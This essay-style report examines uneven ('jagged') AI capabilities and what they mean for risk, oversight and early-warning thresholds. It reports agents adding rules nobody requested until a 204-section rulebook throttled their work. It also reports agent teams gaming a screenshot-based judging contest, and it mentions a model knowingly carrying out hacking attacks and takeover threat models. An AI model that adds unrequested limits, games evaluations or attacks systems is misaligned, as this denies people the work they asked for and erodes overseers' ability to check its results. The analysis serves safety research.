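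Skorburg does not expect the gap between capability and reliability to last, and he thinks it creates a danger of its own. He borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society. He thinks unreliability protects against decisive risks but increases accumulative ones, because people will rebuild their work around AI to get dependable results from it, and some of those changes may be hard to reverse.

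Average reliability can also hide the most serious failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time might do enormous damage in the other 1%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reported safety separately from their overall reliability score. Recent models broke the rules of the airline tasks less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

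### The Golem Problem

Morris and colleagues use the name "Golem Problem" for a system that has superhuman ability in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Such a system is dangerous because it pursues its given goal too literally and fails to anticipate the consequences, whereas Gopnik's golem is a super-intelligent agent that takes over.

Mollick saw a harmless example of uneven ability when he asked Fable 5.2 to build 3D worlds out of code. 凤凰网 reports that the agents made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied and three teams had separately built a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had.

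The agents polished the worlds through a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, with a panel of AI judges voting blind. Teams soon began to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning the agents had an 84-section rulebook that Mollick had not asked for. They added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, approving a new world took about a day, and the agents were finishing only about ten worlds a day.

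In this case, the weakness partly limited the agents, because they slowed themselves down. They also depended on a person to notice that the rules had become excessive, since none of them did. But Mollick did little beyond noticing the problem and having Fable set up a second team to review the process as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output rose above 30 worlds a day and most of the quality checks stayed in place. If AI's dependence on people works like this, it is weak protection, because the AI found and made the repair and Mollick could not fully check it.

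Common sense would not prevent every harmful act by a capable system. A golem causes harm because it does not understand what it is doing, but Mythos 5 seems to have understood at least some of the consequences of its attacks and acted anyway.

### Weak spots in taste and judgement

Mollick's other tests suggest that the most important weaknesses in leading models are no longer the ones infant tests are designed to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and thought Fable 5.2 "almost" qualified. The model still fell well behind people in some areas, but simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main reason.

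One test was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable first made a 15-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, it made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

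He found a similar pattern in academic research. According to 凤凰网, Fable responded to every criticism of a paper on entrepreneurship by adding an analysis and deleting nothing, until the paper was 182 pages long. The model had assigned critics and fact-checkers to nearly every project. They found and patched faults, but none checked whether the whole work had become too long or too dull.

Mollick admits he could not always tell whether the model or his instructions were at fault. His evidence comes from one person's projects, but another test supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability.

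Some basic visual weaknesses may also remain. The AGI Friday post *Fable Falls On Its Face* reports that Fable still could not count fingers. This is one blogger's experience, and such failures have often disappeared with the next model.

Poor judgement could limit a dangerous system if its plan required it to notice that its approach had stopped working. An agent that keeps adding to a failing plan may never finish it. But a system with poor taste in poetry could still find a software flaw. These weaknesses protect people only from harms that require the kind of judgement the system lacks, and an infant test with balls and screens would not reveal whether a system had that judgement.

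### Peaks nobody planned for

Unevenness also makes dangerous abilities harder to predict. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could threaten banks or power grids before anyone had improved their defences. Yudkowsky and colleagues say roughly this kind of surprise occurred in early 2026, when Anthropic "stumbled upon" Mythos's hacking ability.

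Removing a single obstacle can also cause a jump. Mollick's 2025 essay uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it may make many tasks possible at once. In a small example from the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

The jaggedness index compares an unaided model with unaided people, but people and tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that writes excellent code but has poor ideas could still speed up AI research, because much of the work is engineering and people could supply the ideas.

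Morris and colleagues also worry that users who see a model do brilliantly on one task will trust it too much on others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why experience may not correct this misplaced trust. The errors are local and hard to see, so a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to one that looks almost the same. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

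Uneven abilities weaken the argument that dependence on people is a safeguard. People correct an AI's mistakes only if they look for them, and each impressive result gives them less reason to look. A system with obvious weak spots may therefore be safer than one whose weak spots are few and well hidden, even if the second makes fewer mistakes.

### Whether a rising floor is a warning

Morris and colleagues describe general intelligence as a capability floor with peaks of special ability above it. They argue that a rising floor is a sign of danger for two reasons. Planning a biological attack or a complicated cyberattack requires reasoning, technical skill and subject knowledge, so a system with no serious weakness in any of these is better able to carry out the whole plan. A higher floor also makes it easier for dangerous peaks to develop. They recommend tracking the peaks as well, because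 someone who watched only the floor could be taken by surprise.

The argument is plausible, but Morris and colleagues do not test it, and they say researchers still need to find out how jaggedness relates to real risks. The argument also implies that a fall in the jaggedness index could accompany either higher or lower risk. The index falls if a model's weaknesses disappear, which may make it more able to act alone, or if developers remove a dangerous peak in its abilities.

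Whether the floor gives a useful warning depends on which tests it includes. If the floor is a model's lowest z-score, Gemini's rose from −1.02 to 0.47 between the two versions. With the assumed infant test included, it stayed at −3, so someone relying on it would have seen no change while the model improved at everything else. If a later model passed the infant test and was otherwise the same, the floor would jump to 0.47 in a single release. That warning would come late, and the improvement that triggered it might have nothing to do with the danger.

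Infant tests arguably still belong in the floor, because it is supposed to represent general ability, which includes seeing what is going on. Import AI (2026) describes a later framework from Google DeepMind that divides intelligence into ten dimensions. A test of hidden objects would fit under one of them, perception. If researchers averaged it with many other perception tests, one bad result could not keep the whole floor low, but the floor would then depend on how much weight they gave each test.

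It would be more useful to define a separate floor for each danger, meaning the system's weakest ability among those that the harmful plan requires and that neither people nor tools could supply. For a cyberattack, the required abilities might include planning, keeping track of information and recognising a failed approach, but not following a ball behind a screen. Morris and colleagues mention memory and planning as abilities a system would probably need before its strongest abilities had much effect. For an AI that had to keep power stations running without people, the list would include most of what infant physics tests measure, so a rise in those scores would be a warning.

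Researchers could check this with existing models. They could calculate several floors for each model, with and without the infant tests, and see which ones rose before later models crossed the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. If the floor with infant tests gave earlier or more reliable warnings about cyberattack, that would be good evidence for including those tests, even if nobody can yet explain the connection.
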